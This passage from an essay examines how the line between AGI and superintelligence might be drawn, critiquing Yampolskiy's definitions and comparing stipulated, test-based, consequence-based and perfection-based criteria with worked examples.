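Good evidence supports the second step. Yampolskiy lists narrow AI systems that could already estimate what someone's face looks like from a recording of their voice, recover passwords from the sound of typing, and tell a person's sex from a photograph of the back of the eye. He also quotes a thought experiment from LeCun in which a surgeon cuts the million or so fibres of a baby's optic nerve and reconnects them in a random order. All the information would still reach the brain, but LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people. A computer could work equally well with its inputs in any order.

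Most people who use the term AGI mean a system with roughly human breadth, which Yampolskiy calls "human-level AI". His scheme therefore moves the disputed line to between human-level AI and AGI, where it raises the same questions about its location. He also says that his definitions settle the debate over how quickly AI would move from AGI to superintelligence, in favour of a very fast transition. But that debate is about how long it would take to get from human-level AI to a system far beyond human ability, and renaming the second system doesn't shorten that time.

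Yampolskiy's standard for generality may also be impossible to meet. Every prediction program fails on some sequence that another program could learn easily, so no computer program can learn "anything another agent can learn" if the phrase is taken literally. He sometimes limits the requirement to what an agent can learn *efficiently*, and he suggests showing that a task is beyond people by estimating that they would need more than 120 years to learn it. This version is more realistic, but it makes generality depend on learning speed, which comes in degrees.

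Yampolskiy thinks that an agent that combined all the AI abilities of 2020 would have outperformed any individual person on average over all possible problems, but he concedes that it might not have outperformed humanity as a whole. Under definitions that require a superintelligence to beat large groups of experts, there would still be a gap between AGI and superintelligence.

A weaker version of his claim is much more convincing. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, because today's uneven systems already are. By the time a machine meets their definition of AGI, it may have been proving famous theorems for years. So the first AGI might be well on its way to superintelligence when it appears. But this is a prediction about the order in which machines acquire abilities, which could turn out to be wrong, and it doesn't follow from the meanings of "AGI"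 and "superintelligence".

### Four ways to draw the line

Even if no natural line separates AGI from superintelligence, people can still draw one by stipulating it, basing it on a test or on a system's effects, or requiring perfection.

| Method | How sharp is the line? | Can a machine cross it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stipulation | As sharp as its authors make it | Yes | The exact place is arbitrary |
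| Test | Sharp, once someone fixes the tasks and the pass mark | Yes | Different tasks can give a different verdict |
| Consequences | Vague | Probably | The result depends on people as well as the machine |
| Perfection | Very sharp, if "flawless" means infallible | Probably not | It may describe nothing |

Stipulated lines are common and often sensible. A country may set the voting age at eighteen because it needs some rule and age is easy to check, even though nobody becomes wise enough to vote on that exact day. It matters who draws the line, because a company that draws its own can move it when a launch is late. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) observes that when companies such as Microsoft announce that they are aiming past AGI at superintelligence, the distinction becomes largely a matter of managing a particular product and its roadmap.

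Lawmakers might prefer to draw the line at something they can measure, such as the amount of computation used to train a system. That would be easy to check, but the same amount of computation would produce more capable systems over time. Genewein and colleagues estimate that training algorithms improve about threefold a year. At that rate, after five years a developer could reach the same performance with about 1/243 of the computation, and a system that would once have been over the line would fall far below it.

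Tests measure ability more directly. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025), named after a scale for ranking civilisations by their energy use, reserves its highest level for systems that beat teams of experts in every family of tasks by a statistically significant margin. They must also keep getting better at improving themselves, and score close to the maximum on coordination and on acting in the physical world. For each family, the margin is

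*m* = (average lead over the experts) ÷ (*s* / √*n*)

where *n* is the number of tasks and *s* is how much the lead varies from task to task. A typical pass mark is *m* = 2.

Statistical significance, however, is a poor measure of superiority. Suppose a machine leads the experts by an average of 0.1 points out of 100, and *s* is 5 points. With 100 tasks, *m* is 0.2 and the machine fails. With 10,000 tasks, *m* is 2 and it passes, though its lead is just as small. A larger test only makes us more confident that a lead exists. A better rule would require the lead to be significantly greater than some minimum number of points, but someone would have to stipulate that minimum.

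Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that it makes no sense to call a system an AGI without saying which tasks it faces, how often each comes up, and what resources it may use. Suppose a system must succeed at 95 percent of the tasks to count as an AGI, and it succeeds at 96 percent. If the examiners replace a random 2 percent of the tasks with ones it can't do, its score falls to about 94 percent and it no longer counts as an AGI.

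Majumdar states that arbitrarily small changes of this kind can overturn the verdict, but his proof covers only cases where the share of new tasks is larger than the failure rate the definition allows. A system with a perfect score on the original test would still pass after the examiners replaced 4 percent of it with impossible tasks. Very small changes can overturn the verdict only for systems close to the pass mark. This is a reason to distrust narrow passes, but not to give up on testing.

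The line can be drawn by a machine's effects on the world. The clearest example is the "human obsolescence" definition, under which a machine is superintelligent when people can no longer improve on what it does alone. This definition addresses whether there is any thinking left for people to do, which matters to them. But no experiment can show that people contribute exactly nothing. If a trial finds that doctors change a machine's accuracy by somewhere between minus half a point and plus half a point, someone still has to decide whether a half-point change is small enough to ignore. The result may also vary by place. Doctors at one hospital might have learned when to overrule the machine, while those at another only hinder it. Under this definition, the same machine would then be a superintelligence only at the second hospital.

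If "flawless" means infallible, there are no borderline cases and no margins to choose, but nothing physical is likely to qualify. The top of the Legg-Hutter scale has the same problem, since AIXI is at the top and no computer program can reach it.

If "flawless" means, for example, doing as well as possible with the memory and time available, a machine can be flawless. But the best possible program for a 1985 home computer would also be flawless, and it would not be a superintelligence. The strict definition excludes that program only by also requiring that the system be beyond human capability. That phrase is as vague as "far surpasses", so the same sorites series can be constructed for it.

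The choice would have practical effects if a law depended on it. Suppose a treaty required countries to shut down any infallible AI. It wouldn't cover a machine that made one error in a billion answers, and an owner could avoid it by having a machine give one wrong answer a year. Inspectors couldn't prove by testing that any machine was infallible, so countries might never have to shut one down, even if it were doing most of the world's research.
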